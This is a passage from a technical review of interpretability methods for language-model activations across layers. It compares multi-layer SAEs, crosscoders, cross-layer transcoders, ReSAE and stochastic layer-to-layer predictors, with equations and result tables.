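A change of basis between layers could explain why latents do not stay active. Lawson and colleagues tested this by applying the tuned lens, a learned linear map for each layer, to the activations before encoding them. After decoding, they reversed the map with

$$\hat{x} = (I + W_\ell)^{-1}(\hat{x}' - b_\ell),$$

where $\hat{x}'$ is the reconstruction of the translated activation. Unlike the standard version, this SAE can only be used by someone who knows the layer. They had suitable maps for three of the source models.

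| Source model | FVU, standard | FVU, tuned lens | Delta LM loss, standard | Delta LM loss, tuned lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 0.097 | 0.030 | 0.565 | 0.274 |
| Pythia-160m | 0.106 | 0.088 | 0.432 | −0.080 |
| Pythia-410m | 0.081 | 0.073 | 0.414 | 0.827 |

The FVU fell for all three models, most for the smallest. These improvements are hard to interpret because the tuned-lens values measure errors in the translated activations, before the map is reversed. If a map shrinks some direction to a tenth of its length, reversing the map makes any error along that direction ten times as large. This may be why the loss for Pythia-410m rose twice as much with the tuned lens despite the lower FVU.

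The negative value for Pythia-160m means that the source model predicted the text slightly better from the reconstructions than from its own activations. This does not make the reconstructions more faithful, because delta LM loss depends only on the probability of the correct token, and a change in the predictions can lower it. For Pythia-70m, Lawson and colleagues also measured how far the whole set of predicted probabilities moved, and the tuned lens did not reduce that difference.

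The all-token ratio fell to between 37 and 41%, so each latent's activity covered a narrower range of layers. The one-token ratio rose, but partly because its denominator, the spread over all tokens, had shrunk. Translating the layers did not make the latents clearly more general, as it should have if a change of basis were the main obstacle to sharing.

The single-layer SAEs are further evidence against this explanation. In Pythia-70m, translating the activations with the tuned lens made an SAE trained on one layer worse at reconstructing the others. If the translation had aligned the layers, reconstruction should have improved. However, the tuned lens was trained to predict the next token, so it may be the wrong map for aligning layers. A map trained to make the activations at different layers as similar as possible would be a better test.

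### The source model or the TopK rule

The SAE itself could also be the reason that latents stay active for only a few layers. TopK keeps only the 32 highest-scoring latents, so whether one latent is active depends on the scores of all the others. Suppose a latent scores 2.0 at both layer 5 and layer 6, but the 32nd-highest score rises from 1.9 to 2.1. The latent switches off at layer 6, even though the information is still in the source model's activations.

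In GPT2-XL, activations grow in length by about 4.5% per layer. If the SAE rescales them to a fixed length, the score of an unchanged feature falls by about 4% per layer and halves after 16 layers. A latent just above the cutoff would therefore soon become inactive, but a strong one should stay active for many layers.

A rough calculation suggests that the source model's own changes are too small to explain the short runs. In Pythia-1b, the groupings of Ghilardi and colleagues imply an average angle of about 29° between neighbouring layers in the seven pairs they merged first, or a cosine similarity of 0.88. If an activation of length 1 consists mainly of 32 perpendicular latents of equal strength, which together explain 90% of its squared length, each latent accounts for 0.028 of the squared length. Replacing one latent with another then changes the activation by a squared distance of 0.056.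 The squared distance between neighbouring layers is $2 - 2 \times 0.88 = 0.24$, which corresponds to replacing only about four of the 32 latents.

At that rate, a latent would stay active for about seven layers on average, and the one-token ratio would be roughly 20 to 35% instead of 1 to 10%. The calculation ignores the mean activation, which makes layers look more similar, and it assumes that latents are perpendicular and equally strong, which real ones are not. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that the SAE switches off latents it could have kept active.

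One reason may be that the SAE has so many latents. If several respond to slightly different versions of the same feature, a small change in the activation can make one replace another. Consistent with this, Lawson and colleagues found that activity was spread more evenly over the layers when more latents could be active at once, and less evenly when there were more latents in total. However, they measured this over many tokens, not within a single one.

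It would be easy to check how much TopK contributes. Researchers could record each latent's score before TopK is applied and see whether it stays high at layers where the latent is inactive. They could also replace TopK after training with a fixed threshold, as He and colleagues do, chosen so that the same number of latents is active on average. Each latent then switches on or off independently of the others. Or they could train the multi-layer SAE with JumpReLU, one of the five SAE types compared in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), which learns a separate threshold for each latent. If latents stayed active across more layers with a threshold, competition between them would be part of the explanation.

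Ghilardi and colleagues' results agree with the multi-layer SAE's all-token results. Within each group of layers, latents tended to be most active at one layer but were also active at its neighbours, more so in larger source models. Because they also summed activity over many tokens, these results do not show whether a latent stays active across layers for a single token. They found that the latents of SAEs shared by similar layers were about as easy to interpret as those of single-layer SAEs, judging by how well a language model could predict their activity from a short description. The scores fell when the groups included less similar layers.

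### Choosing a layer, or removing what the layers share

Later methods avoid some of the difficulties of one SAE for all layers by giving it less to reconstruct. Shi, Li and colleagues built RouteSAE, in which a small network called a router chooses one layer for each token. They tested it on layers 3 to 11 of the instruction-following version of Llama 3.2 1B. The router adds up a token's activations from these layers and computes a probability for each layer:

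$$p = \mathrm{softmax}\Big(W_{\mathrm{router}} \sum_{i} x_i\Big).$$

The shared SAE then reconstructs only the activation from the layer with the highest probability, multiplied by that probability. The router adds very few parameters because its matrix has just one row per layer.

RouteSAE, which covers several layers, had a normalised squared error of about 0.18, compared with 0.15 for a TopK SAE trained only on layer 11. The difference is small, but RouteSAE does not have to reconstruct every layer for each token. Its router also trains on the same reconstruction error as the SAE, so it can learn to choose layers that are easy to reconstruct. The router gives the most weight to layers at both ends of the range, not just the earliest ones. When Shi, Li and colleagues replaced the learned router with one that gave every layer equal weight, the error rose to about 0.25.

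RouteSAE's latents were also easier to interpret. GPT-4o rated 100 latents from each SAE on a scale from 1 to 5, and the average was above 4.4 for RouteSAE, compared with 3.7 to just over 4.0 for the layer-11 SAE. Even the version without a learned router scored higher than the layer-11 SAE, so part of the benefit seems to come from training on multiple layers. But RouteSAE uses only one layer per token, so it cannot follow a feature through the network. Shi, Li and colleagues acknowledge that it is not yet well suited to finding features that span layers.

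Poduval and colleagues take nearly the opposite approach in ReSAE. They train a separate SAE at each selected layer, but first subtract whatever a linear map can predict from the previous selected layer:

$$r_{m+1} = x_{m+1} - (A_m x_m + c_m).$$

Here $x_m$ is the token's activation at the $m$-th selected layer, and $A_m$ and $c_m$ are the fitted map and offset. The map can account for a feature that persists from one layer to the next, even if its direction has changed. The next SAE then needs no latent for that feature, whereas a multi-layer SAE would need one for each direction. But ReSAE needs a large matrix for each pair of consecutive selected layers, and it can only process an activation together with the same token's activation at the previous selected layer.

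## Modelling all the layers of a token together

ReSAE uses a token's activation at one layer to process its activation at the next, because the two are closely related. The shared GLP and the multi-layer SAE cannot learn this relation, since each of their training examples contains an activation from only one layer. This matters little for repairing steered activations at layer 7, but a model of a token's whole path through the network has to learn the relation.

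### Good samples at every layer are not enough

Suppose a token had only one number at each of two neighbouring layers, $a$ and then $b$. Over many tokens, each number follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The difference between them then has a variance of

$$\mathrm{Var}(b-a) = 1 + 1 - 2 \times 0.9 = 0.2.$$

A layer-conditioned model would get this wrong even if it had learned both layers perfectly. It generates $a$ and $b$ separately, so their correlation is 0 and the variance of their difference is 2, ten times the true value. In a transformer, the difference between neighbouring layers is what the later layer adds to the residual stream. In the generated pairs, the later layer would therefore appear to change its input far more than it really does.

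Testing one layer at a time cannot reveal the problem, because FD is zero for $a$ and $b$ separately. Computing FD on the pairs would give 0.61, since their covariance matrix includes the correlation. But this test needs many samples for a real transformer. A token's activations at all 16 layers of Llama 3.2 1B contain 32,768 numbers, and the bias of FD can grow with the square of that count. Keeping the bias at the level of a single-layer test could take 256 times as many samples, or about 13 million instead of 50,000.

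The change between neighbouring layers is much easier to check. With 2,048 independent coordinates like the one in the example, the average squared change would almost always lie between 0.18 and 0.22 for a real token and between 1.8 and 2.2 for a generated one, so a single token would be enough to distinguish real from generated.

Starting the shared GLP from the same noise at each layer would not link the layers correctly. Sampling is otherwise deterministic, so in the example $a$ and $b$ would be identical and the variance of their difference would be 0, which is also wrong. The correct variance depends on how the two layers vary together, but a layer-conditioned model is trained on each layer's activations separately.

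### How a crosscoder works

In October 2024, researchers at Anthropic introduced the crosscoder, a type of SAE that reconstructs a token's activations at several layers at once. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, describe the work as preliminary, like results shown at a lab meeting. A crosscoder has one set of latents but a separate encoder and decoder for each layer:

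$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{\ell} W^{\ell}_{\mathrm{enc}}\,x_\ell + b\Big), \qquad \hat{x}_\ell = W^{\ell}_{\mathrm{dec}}\,f + b_\ell.$$

The encoders' outputs add up to a single score for each latent, and each decoder uses the same latents to rebuild the activation at its own layer. The training loss is

$$\sum_\ell \lVert x_\ell - \hat{x}_\ell \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i \sum_\ell \lVert d_i^{\,\ell} \rVert,$$

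where $d_i^{\,\ell}$ is the vector that latent $i$ writes at layer $\ell$, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the loss favours sparse solutions. Lindsey and colleagues rescale each layer's activations separately beforehand so that all layers count about equally.

The second part of the loss penalizes each latent's activity in proportion to the sum of the lengths of the vectors it writes at each layer. If a latent writes a vector of length 1 at each of four layers, its penalty is 4 times its activity, the same as the total for four equally active single-layer latents that each write one such vector. Treating the four vectors as one long vector would give a length of 2 and halve the shared latent's penalty. Lindsey and colleagues chose to sum the lengths because this makes layer-specific latents easier to find and allows a direct comparison with the loss of ordinary SAEs.

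Unlike a latent in a multi-layer SAE, a crosscoder latent can have a different direction at each layer, so a single latent can represent a feature whose direction changes with depth. A crosscoder latent is defined by the tokens on which it is active.

### Comparison with one SAE per layer

Lindsey and colleagues trained crosscoders on all layers of an 18-layer transformer and compared them with sets of 18 single-layer SAEs. They varied the number of latents and the length of training to find the best version of each for a given amount of compute.

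With the same total number of latents, the crosscoder had a substantially lower loss. It had far more parameters in this comparison, because each of its latents has an encoder and a decoder vector at all 18 layers. But the extra vectors help only if the same latent is useful at several layers, so the result is still good evidence that the layers share a lot of structure.

With the same compute, the crosscoder did worse than separate SAEs. Training a crosscoder with 10,000 latents takes as much compute as training 18 SAEs with 10,000 latents each. At large compute budgets, the crosscoder needed about twice as much compute as the SAEs to reach the same loss. Separate SAEs are therefore the better choice for researchers who only want good reconstructions at every layer.

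The crosscoder's main advantage is that it describes each token with fewer active latents. If a feature persists through ten layers, ten separate SAEs each need an active latent for it, while a crosscoder may need only one. Lindsey and colleagues found that the crosscoder had much lower reconstruction error than separate SAEs for the same number of active latents across the whole network.

They also tried to save compute by restricting each latent to a window of neighbouring layers. The loss improved steadily as the window grew from one layer to all 18, without levelling off. A windowed crosscoder did about as well as a smaller full one that used the same compute. In contrast, Ghilardi and colleagues found that the quality of SAEs shared by groups of layers fell faster once a group included dissimilar layers. The difference may arise because those SAEs have to use the same direction at every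 layer in a group.

### How many layers a latent covers

The length of a latent's decoder vector at each layer shows where the latent contributes to the reconstruction. In a random sample of 50 latents, Lindsey and colleagues found that most peaked at one layer and were weaker before and after it. Some declined abruptly, but many declined gradually and still had sizeable vectors at most or all layers. A gradual rise could mean that several layers build the feature together, or that one layer creates it and later layers amplify it.

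The directions of these vectors also drifted substantially with depth, even at layers where the latent remained strong, though they were much more similar across layers than chance would predict. Lindsey and colleagues found a possible cause by training a crosscoder on the residual stream just before a feed-forward step and on the output of that step. Many latents appeared in both places, but their two directions were only weakly related on average. The feed-forward step seems to copy many features into new directions without otherwise changing them.

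This is hard to reconcile with Lawson and colleagues' tuned-lens experiment, in which translating the layers into a common basis did not make latents clearly more general. One explanation is that the features' directions change independently of each other from layer to layer. A linear map for Llama 3.2 1B is fully determined by where it sends 2,048 independent directions. If a layer represents tens of thousands of features that change independently, no single linear map can undo all the changes.

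Decoder vectors may exaggerate how many layers a latent depends on. Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026), in *fmxcoders*, trained crosscoders on eight middle layers of four language models and measured this dependence directly. They set the activation at one layer to zero, recorded the relative change $S_i^\ell$ in each latent's activity, and repeated this for every layer. They then computed

$$c_i = \frac{\sum_\ell S_i^\ell}{\max_\ell S_i^\ell},$$

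which is 1 if a latent depends on a single layer and 8 if it depends equally on all eight. For Pythia-410m, the average was about 2. The same formula applied to the lengths of the decoder vectors gave an average above 7.

Demou and colleagues conclude that most latents are effectively driven by one or two layers. But a latent can score 2 while using five layers, if its activity falls by 80% without one layer and by 20% without each of four others. More importantly, the score measures which layers a latent reads from, while decoder vectors show which layers it helps to reconstruct. If neighbouring layers contain nearly the same information, a latent can read a feature from one layer and still reconstruct it correctly at all eight.

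### Should one code describe every layer?

Lawson and colleagues first planned to join a token's activations at all layers into one long vector and train an SAE on it, which is essentially what a crosscoder does. They chose the multi-layer SAE instead, mainly because an SAE trained on the joined vector gives each latent a single activity value per token, covering all layers, so researchers cannot plot how the latent's activity changes from layer to layer.

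A crosscoder latent is limited because it contributes to the layers in fixed proportions. If it writes vectors of equal length at layers 3 and 9, but for some token the feature is present only at layer 3, the latent will add an error to the reconstruction at layer 9 unless other latents cancel it. Many latents in the multi-layer SAE were active at different layers for different tokens, which a single crosscoder latent cannot represent. Part of that pattern may come from the TopK rule, though, so it is unclear how often real features behave this way.

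Lawson and colleagues also object that the latents can be computed only after the source model has run through every layer, which makes the usual single-layer measures, such as delta LM loss, harder to apply. For example, a basic crosscoder can use layer 12 when it reconstructs layer 5, so information that attention first brought in at layer 10 could leak into the layer 5 reconstruction and make the source model's predictions look better than they should.

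Causal crosscoders, as defined in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, solve this by letting each latent read only from the current layer and earlier ones. Lindsey and colleagues tested a stricter design, in which each latent reads from one layer and writes to that layer and all later ones. It used compute slightly more efficiently than the basic crosscoder but needed three to four times as many latents to do equally well.

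Their last objection is that early and late layers probably represent different things about a token, so encoding them together may not make sense. A crosscoder can handle this by using some latents only at early layers and others only at late ones. The lower loss with the same number of latents suggests that enough features persist across layers to make a shared code worthwhile.

The argument for modelling the layers together is that a feature spread over several of them is counted only once. Lindsey and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which a network combines two features into a third, then passes all three on through later layers. Separate SAEs would represent this with 13 latents and many connections, most of which only indicate that a feature persists, while an ideal crosscoder would need three latents. Lawson and colleagues acknowledge that joining the layers may be better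 for finding concepts that the network encodes through activity at several layers at once.

A crosscoder is therefore better for studying what a token's path through the network contains as a whole, while a multi-layer SAE is more informative about the layer at which a feature appears for a particular token.

### Crosscoders on open models

Demou and colleagues also compared crosscoders with one SAE per layer on four open models. Their crosscoders have 16,384 latents, with 64 active per token on average. For each method, the table gives the FVU, then a score out of 100 for how well the best single latent identifies a text's category, such as its language or topic. The last two columns show fmxcoders, a modified design with as many parameters as the standard crosscoder.

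| Source model | One SAE per layer | Standard crosscoder | fmxcoder | fmxcoder with masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.074, 65.7 | 0.130, 67.6 | 0.064, 78.3 | 0.067, 73.5 |
| Pythia-410m | 0.008, 65.0 | 0.014, 47.4 | 0.008, 74.3 | 0.009, 68.1 |
| Pythia-1.4b | 0.022, 64.6 | 0.031, 47.0 | 0.022, 78.4 | 0.023, 71.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.130, 64.8 | 0.219, 51.2 | 0.137, 81.9 | 0.139, 73.0 |

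The standard crosscoder left 43 to 76% more variance unexplained than the SAEs. This comparison may be unfair to the crosscoder, because if each SAE also had 64 active latents, eight SAEs could together use 512 per token to the crosscoder's 64. Demou and colleagues took the SAE settings from an earlier paper, and each of their crosscoder results comes from a single training run.

The fmxcoder does not give every layer its own independent weights. It assigns a small matrix to each coordinate $j$, each latent $i$ and each layer $\ell$, and computes the encoder weight as

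$$E_{j,i,\ell} = \mathrm{Tr}\big(A_j\,B_i\,C_\ell\big),$$

with a similar formula for the decoder. The matrices $A_j$ and $B_i$ are the same at every layer, so what the fmxcoder learns at one layer also changes its weights at the others.

With this change, the crosscoder reconstructed activations about as well as the SAEs. A standard crosscoder could in principle learn the same weights, so its higher error must come from how it was trained, not from a limit on what it can represent. Longer training might close much of the gap. In Pythia-410m, a simpler factorised version had about the same error as the standard crosscoder. It modelled all eight layers with an eighth of the parameters, roughly as many as a single-layer SAE has.

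Masking is meant to make latents depend on more layers. For each token, Demou and colleagues set each layer's activation to zero with 5% probability, so about a third of tokens lose at least one layer. The fmxcoder still has to reconstruct all eight layers. For Pythia-410m, masking roughly doubled the average dependence score from 2 to 4, but only when combined with the shared weights.

The unmasked fmxcoder had better classification scores than the standard crosscoder, even though its latents depended on about as few layers. Depending on few layers is therefore unlikely to be the main reason the standard crosscoder did poorly. Masking is still interesting because filling in a missing layer from the others requires modelling how the layers vary together. The error at the masked layers alone would directly measure how well a model does this.

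A crosscoder can have a low FVU at every layer and still fail to capture the changes between layers. In the earlier example of two numbers with a correlation of 0.9, an FVU of 0.1 for each number can give very different FVUs for the change. If the two errors are independent, the error in the difference has a variance of 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, which equals the variance of the difference itself, so the FVU of the change is 1. If the errors have a correlation of 0.9, the FVU of the change is only 0.1. A crosscoder should have more strongly correlated errors than separate SAEs, since a feature missing from its latents is missing at every layer. Researchers could check this with existing crosscoders.

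The largest public collection is *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), which Google DeepMind (2025) released in December. It includes crosscoders for all five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Each crosscoder covers four layers, at 25, 50, 65 and 85% of the network's depth, and has between 64,000 and one million latents. Each latent reads from one layer and can write to that layer and any later ones among the four.

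McDougall and colleagues reduced the crosscoder's training time by starting from single-layer SAEs. They went through the layers in order and selected latents from each SAE, skipping any that closely matched one already chosen from an earlier layer. After training, the decoder vectors were still fairly similar to their starting values. They take this as a sign that single-layer latents are good approximations of what a crosscoder needs to learn. It could also mean that training doesn't move the vectors far from wherever they start, which they could test by training another crosscoder from random values.

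### Cross-layer transcoders

A transcoder is a relative of the SAE that predicts the output of a feed-forward step from its input. In a cross-layer transcoder, latents that read from one layer help to predict the feed-forward outputs at that layer and all later ones:

$$\hat{m}_{\ell} = \sum_{k \le \ell} W^{k \to \ell}_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z_k + b_{\ell}.$$

Here $z_k$ contains the latents that read from layer $k$, and $\hat{m}_\ell$ is the predicted output of the feed-forward step at layer $\ell$. A cross-layer transcoder therefore models what the layers compute rather than the activations. Researchers use it mainly to trace how features at one layer lead to features at another.

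A cross-layer transcoder needs a separate decoder for every pair of layers, including each layer paired with itself, so its size grows with the square of the depth. In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) trained one on Llama 3.2 1B with 65,536 latents per layer. The model's 16 layers require 136 decoders, for a total of about 20 billion parameters, more than 15 times as many as the source model. Training took 17 hours on eight H100 processors. McDougall and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest Gemma 3 models.

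Draye and colleagues report that their cross-layer transcoders explain 70 to 80% of the variance in GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B, but do not compare them with single-layer transcoders. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations* (2026) makes this comparison on an image model, ViT-B/32. The two types performed very similarly when they replaced the feed-forward steps. Both worked well when they replaced the last few layers, but poorly when they replaced every layer for all tokens.

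The main benefit again seems to be a shorter description. McDougall and colleagues found that cross-layer transcoders needed fewer latents than single-layer ones to account for the same share of the influences on a prediction. However, a short description can be wrong about the intermediate steps. If a network computes something in two stages, a latent at the first stage could write the final result directly to the later layer, bypassing the second stage. Lindsey and colleagues warn that a crosscoder's causal account probably differs from what the source model does. Low reconstruction error would not rule this out. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) shows that reconstructing individual steps accurately does not guarantee a faithful replacement of the whole model.

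### What a joint diffusion model would need

Crosscoders and cross-layer transcoders learn from several layers together, but neither can generate activations or estimate how likely they are. Nobody appears to have published a diffusion or flow model that models the activations of several layers jointly. The shared GLP of Luo and colleagues covers 16 layers but, like UniSteer, receives one activation at a time.

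Size is one obstacle. A GLP that modelled all 32,768 numbers with the same proportions would be 16 times as wide and have 16 times as many internal units per block. Its matrices would have 256 times as many entries, so the 12-block version would grow from 1.7 billion to more than 400 billion parameters. A network could avoid most of this growth by treating a token's 16 activations as a sequence. It could use the same matrices at every layer, as the shared GLP does, and add attention to carry information between layers.

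The similarity between layers also makes their differences hard to learn. In the example with two numbers, after rescaling both directions to the same length, the sum has a variance of 1.9 and the difference a variance of 0.1. In an equal mixture of data and noise, the noise therefore has ten times the variance of the difference, and the diffusion model can learn little about it. Researchers could avoid this by modelling the first layer's activation and then what each later layer adds, rescaling each addition separately. Each addition depends on the activations it is added to, so the model would have to predict each layer from the ones before it.

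## Predicting one layer from the one before

Predicting the layers one after another is an exact way to build a joint model, because any joint distribution equals a product of such steps:

$$p(x_1,\ldots,x_L) = p(x_1)\,p(x_2\mid x_1)\,p(x_3\mid x_1,x_2)\cdots p(x_L\mid x_1,\ldots,x_{L-1}).$$

A model built this way draws an activation for layer 1, then one for layer 2 given layer 1, and so on up the network. Equivalently, it can draw only the addition $u_{\ell+1}$ and add it to $x_\ell$. For the two numbers with a correlation of 0.9, it draws $a$ and then draws the change from a normal distribution with mean $-0.1a$ and variance 0.19. Over many tokens, the changes have the correct variance of 0.2, whereas the layer-conditioned model gave 2.

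A simpler model lets each layer depend only on the one before it, which leaves a series of steps $p(x_{\ell+1}\mid x_\ell)$. One network could learn all 15 steps for Llama 3.2 1B, but it would need the layer number as an input. *Chaos in reason* (2026), which treats a language model as a dynamical system, notes that every layer has its own weights, so the rule for getting to the next layer changes at every step.

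### Why the next activation is uncertain

Nothing random happens between the layers of a transformer. The same text always gives the same activations. The uncertainty comes from looking at one token at a time. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) writes out what attention adds to token $i$, which in the notation used here is

$$a_{i,\ell} = \mathrm{Attn}_\ell\big(x_{1,\ell-1},\,x_{2,\ell-1},\,\ldots,\,x_{i,\ell-1}\big).$$

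The addition depends on every token up to and including $i$. Two tokens in different texts could have nearly the same activation at layer 7, and attention would still bring different information to each at layer 8. The distribution $p(x_8\mid x_7)$ describes how widely the possible layer 8 activations spread. Only the first token of a text has a layer 8 activation fully determined by its layer 7 activation, because it has no earlier tokens to attend to.

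Researchers can either model this spread or give the predictor attention so that it can read the other tokens' activations. With attention, the next layer's activations have a single correct value, so the predictor doesn't need to model a distribution. But it then needs the activations of the whole text as input, so it cannot generate one token's path through the layers in isolation.

A token's earlier activations also contain clues about the next layer. The difference between layers 6 and 7 reflects what attention has just brought in, which gives some information about the other tokens. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason to look further back. In five of the seven model families studied, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer tends to undo part of what the previous layer has just added. The cosine similarity between the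 additions of neighbouring layers averaged about −0.2, and the effect was strongest in the first two-thirds of the layers. Changing the strength of one layer's addition changed the next layer's correction roughly in proportion.

A similarity of −0.2 means the previous addition accounts for only about 4% of the squared length of the next one. Whatever the later layer corrects must also be present in $x_\ell$, so a powerful enough predictor could detect it there. A simple predictor might do slightly better with the last two layers as input instead of one.

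These reversals may help explain why the multi-layer SAE's latents stay active for so few layers, since a feature that one layer adds and the next removes doesn't persist. The reversals can't explain this in GPT-2, where Patrawala and colleagues found no consistent reversals.

### Copying the previous layer

The simplest way to predict a layer's activations is to copy those of the layer before. Neighbouring layers are similar, so this copy can score very well, and other predictors look better than they are if nobody reports the copy's score.

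In the two-number example, copying $a$ explains 80% of the variance of $b$. The best linear prediction, $0.9a$, explains 81%. That would sound like a successful linear model, but it removes only 5% of the error that copying leaves. A more informative score divides the predictor's error by the error of the copy:

$$E = \frac{\sum \lVert x_{\ell+1} - \hat{x}_{\ell+1} \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert x_{\ell+1} - x_\ell \rVert^2}.$$

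Copying scores 1, a perfect prediction scores 0, and the linear prediction in the example scores 0.95.

Copying a layer's input to its output is the same as removing the layer, so experiments that remove layers measure how much damage copying does. Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity*, removed layers one at a time from Pythia, Mistral and OLMo models and tested each on ten datasets. How much a layer changed its input predicted the damage poorly, with a correlation to the effect on accuracy of −0.46 in Pythia, −0.23 in Mistral and −0.15 in OLMo.

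Layer 16 of OLMo barely changes its input, yet removing it cut accuracy by 66% on average. Hinostroza and colleagues explain this as a snowball effect, in which later layers amplify a small change. A predictor can therefore come very close to the next activation and still miss a small change that strongly affects the model's output. Detecting this error requires putting the predicted activation back into the source model, as in the delta LM loss test.

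### Random paths through GPT-2

Sarfati, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Lines of Thought in Large Language Models*, modelled the spread directly. They cut Thoreau's *Walden* into thousands of 50-token pieces, ran each piece through GPT-2 medium, and recorded the last token's activation after each of the 24 layers. The model has 355 million parameters, and each activation has 1,024 coordinates.

At each layer they found the perpendicular directions along which the cloud of activations extends furthest. The matrix $U_\ell$ contains these directions in order, and $\sigma_i(\ell)$ measures how far the cloud extends along the $i$-th one. They then predict a later layer $m$ from layer $\ell$ with

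$$x_m = U_m\,\Lambda\,U_\ell^{\top} x_\ell + w, \qquad \Lambda_{ii} = \frac{\sigma_i(m)}{\sigma_i(\ell)}.$$

Read from right to left, this expresses the activation in the directions of layer $\ell$, stretches each coordinate by the amount the whole cloud has stretched, and turns the result into the directions of layer $m$. The last term, $w$, is random noise that stands for everything the map misses, including what attention brings in. Its variance in each coordinate is

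$$\alpha e^{\lambda m}, \qquad \alpha \approx 0.64,\quad \lambda \approx 0.18,$$

which grows by about 20% per layer. Part of that growth simply reflects the growing length of the activations.

Sarfati and colleagues also turned this into an equation for a continuous path through the network, of the type that physicists use for a particle drifting in a fluid:

$$dx = \big(\dot{U}U^{\top} + U\dot{S}U^{\top}\big)\,x\,dt + \sqrt{\alpha\lambda e^{\lambda t}}\;dW.$$

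Here $t$ is the depth, a dot means the rate of change with depth, and $S$ is a diagonal matrix of the logarithms of the $\sigma_i$. The first term in the brackets rotates the cloud, the second stretches it, and $dW$ adds a small amount of random noise at every depth.

They describe this as a model with few parameters, which is true of the noise, since it needs only $\alpha$ and $\lambda$. But the directions need 24 matrices of 1,024 × 1,024, which contain about 25 million numbers. This is still only 7% of the size of GPT-2 medium.

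A smaller version might be possible. When Sarfati and colleagues kept only the 256 leading directions after every layer, the output stayed close to the original. The KL divergence between the two, which is zero when probability distributions are identical, was about 10% of the value for unrelated texts. But the 256 directions rotate slowly from layer to layer, so no single set works throughout the network.

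### How well the simulated paths match

The predicted activations, as a group, closely resemble real ones. Sarfati and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell the two apart for predictions from one to nine layers ahead. Its accuracy was between 46 and 61%, compared with 50% for guessing. Paths simulated with the continuous equation from layer 12 to layer 16 also overlapped closely with real ones when plotted along the four leading directions.

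Most of this agreement follows from how the map is built. It stretches and rotates the cloud of activations at layer $\ell$ so that its spread in every direction exactly matches that of the cloud at layer $m$. A linear classifier can then barely tell the predicted activations from the real ones, even if the map sends individual tokens to the wrong places. Shuffling the predictions among the tokens would not improve the classifier's accuracy or change the plots.

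The size of the noise suggests that the map sends many tokens to the wrong places. Sarfati and colleagues report that the noise's variance depends only on the layer they predict, so predicting layer 20 from layer 19 leaves as much error as predicting it from layer 10. The error from copying, by contrast, shrinks as the two layers get closer.

One possible reason is that the map always matches the $i$-th direction at one layer with the $i$-th direction at the next. If the activations spread almost equally far along two directions, a small change can swap their order, and the map then exchanges the information along them.

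Over a step as short as one layer, the continuous equation also adds noise with a variance of only about $\alpha(e^{\lambda(\ell+1)} - e^{\lambda \ell})$, a sixth of the error that Sarfati and colleagues measured for the same step. Their simulation may still describe the cloud well, but it doesn't reliably represent how uncertain one token's next activation is.

The pattern depends on training. In a GPT-2 with random weights, the errors were far from normally distributed and their variance no longer followed the formula. When the researchers randomised only layers 13 to 24, the paths stopped moving forward after layer 12 and just spread out around that point.

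### Subtracting what a linear map can predict

ReSAE also uses a linear map, but Poduval and colleagues fit it to pairs of activations from the same token, so it has to predict each token's activation. The fitted map should do at least as well as copying the earlier activation, because copying is itself a linear map (the identity matrix with no offset). But its high share of explained variance could come mostly from information that the residual stream carries forward unchanged.

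Poduval and colleagues fitted the maps on 500,000 tokens and then trained an SAE with 65,536 latents on the remainder at each selected layer. In Pythia-1.4B they selected layers 0, 6, 12 and 18. In Gemma-2-9B they tried gaps of four, six and eight layers. To rebuild an activation, they start from the reconstruction at the previous selected layer, apply the map, and add the output of the new SAE:

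$$\hat{x}_{m+1} = A_m\hat{x}_m + c_m + \hat{r}_{m+1}.$$

This is the step-by-step factorisation with each random draw replaced by a reconstruction. They compared it with ordinary SAEs they trained on the full activations at the same layers.

| Test | Ordinary SAEs | ReSAEs |
|---|---|---|
| FVU, Pythia-1.4B, 40 to 320 active latents | 0.098–0.177 | 0.136–0.220 |
| Rise in loss with all selected layers replaced in sequence, Gemma-2-9B | 1.591–2.371 | 0.743–1.093 |
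| Accuracy of a classifier that uses the five best latents, Gemma-2-9B | 0.865 | 0.901 |

ReSAEs reconstructed the activations less accurately than ordinary SAEs but damaged Gemma's predictions about half as much. The probability of the correct token fell to between 34 and 48% of its original value with ReSAEs, and to between 9 and 20% with ordinary SAEs. In Pythia-1.4B, ReSAEs did less damage only with 160 or more active latents per layer. Poduval and colleagues conclude that subtracting the predictable part lets each SAE capture what the later layers use.

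Part of the gain may come simply from using more latents. Once every token's activations at the last selected layer are replaced, the rest of the transformer receives only that reconstruction, so it alone determines the loss. An ordinary SAE builds it from 160 active latents. A ReSAE also carries forward the reconstructions of all the earlier selected layers, so with seven selected layers it can draw on 7 × 160 = 1,120 active latents. Comparing it with an ordinary SAE that has 1,120 active latents at the last selected layer would show how much of the gain comes from the extra latents.

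ReSAE latents also overlapped less with each other, but they were not better for every kind of edit. One test removes latents linked to a misleading attribute and checks whether a classifier stops relying on it. On Pythia-1.4B, ordinary SAEs scored higher at every number of active latents when latents were removed at all four layers together. With 160 active latents, ordinary SAEs scored −0.013 and ReSAEs scored −0.124. Negative scores mean that the edits did more harm than good. Some edits may still require information that the map could have predicted.

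### Small networks that imitate a layer

A forward self-model is a small network with attention that predicts a later layer's activations from an earlier layer's, across the whole text. *Forward Self-Model Checkpoints* describes one that predicts layer 8 of Llama 3.2 1B from layer 7. Its developers trained it with squared error on 100 million tokens of web text. It has 26.2 million parameters, only about one million of them in its single attention head.

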